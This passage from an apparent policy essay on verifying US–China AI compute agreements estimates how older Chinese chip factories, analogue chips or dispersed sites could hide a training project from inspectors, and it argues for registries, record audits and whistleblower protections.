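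That month, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for countries to cooperate on governing AI (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*). Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Counting chips couldn't verify that promise, because the same chips can run AI that advises commanders or AI that replaces them.

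According to Belfield, a draft AI law that Chinese legal scholars proposed in 2024 would use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Later that year, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers signed a joint statement with Western colleagues in Venice. It called for research on methods that might one day let countries verify each other's declarations of large training runs. These proposals don't commit Beijing to anything, but they suggest that verification has some support in China.

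### Could old factories make AI chips in secret?

China has many factories that make chips at 28 nm or above, and inspectors couldn't watch all of them closely. Such a factory can make AI chips like Google's first accelerator, which was made with a 28 nm process and entered use in 2015. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second and used at most 75 watts. About 215,000 of them would match the peak 8-bit speed of 10,000 H100s. At 150 good chips per wafer, making them would take about 1,400 wafers, or 0.3% of SMIC's monthly output. A factory could easily hide that many wafers among those for car and appliance chips.

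Hiding the rest of the project would be harder. Google's chip could only run trained models, and its memory had about 1% of an H100's bandwidth, so a chip for training would need a new design and better memory. Workers would have to package and test 215,000 chips, install them in tens of thousands of servers and connect them. The chips alone would draw 16 megawatts, enough for satellites to find the site unless its owner disguised it or split it up. The developers would also need to write training software for an unfamiliar chip.

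Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories can't make frontier chips today. If they ever could, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factories to be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. These arguments are less reassuring if a known factory secretly makes an extra product. To detect that, inspectors would have to check the factory's records of wafers, masks and shipments, as well as the companies that package its chips.

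With efficient analogue chips, power use and cooling would no longer give away a secret project, but the project would still need a great deal of hardware. Even if each of Peking University's chips held 100 times as many cells as it does now, one copy of the Kimi K2 model would fill about 10,000 chips. Every chip would also need converters and links, and engineers would have to correct for the differences between chips. Suppliers and employees would know about the work, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective ways of finding violations.

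A developer could also divide the chips among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes surprise inspections, because evidence at one site could expose the whole network. But inspectors must first suspect a site, and a room of low-power analogue chips would give them little reason to.

A secret project would be much easier once analogue AI chips were common, because engineers would know how to use them, the software would exist, and a large order would attract little attention. A treaty would therefore need to add these chips to its registry before then, even if the first versions were too weak to train large models.
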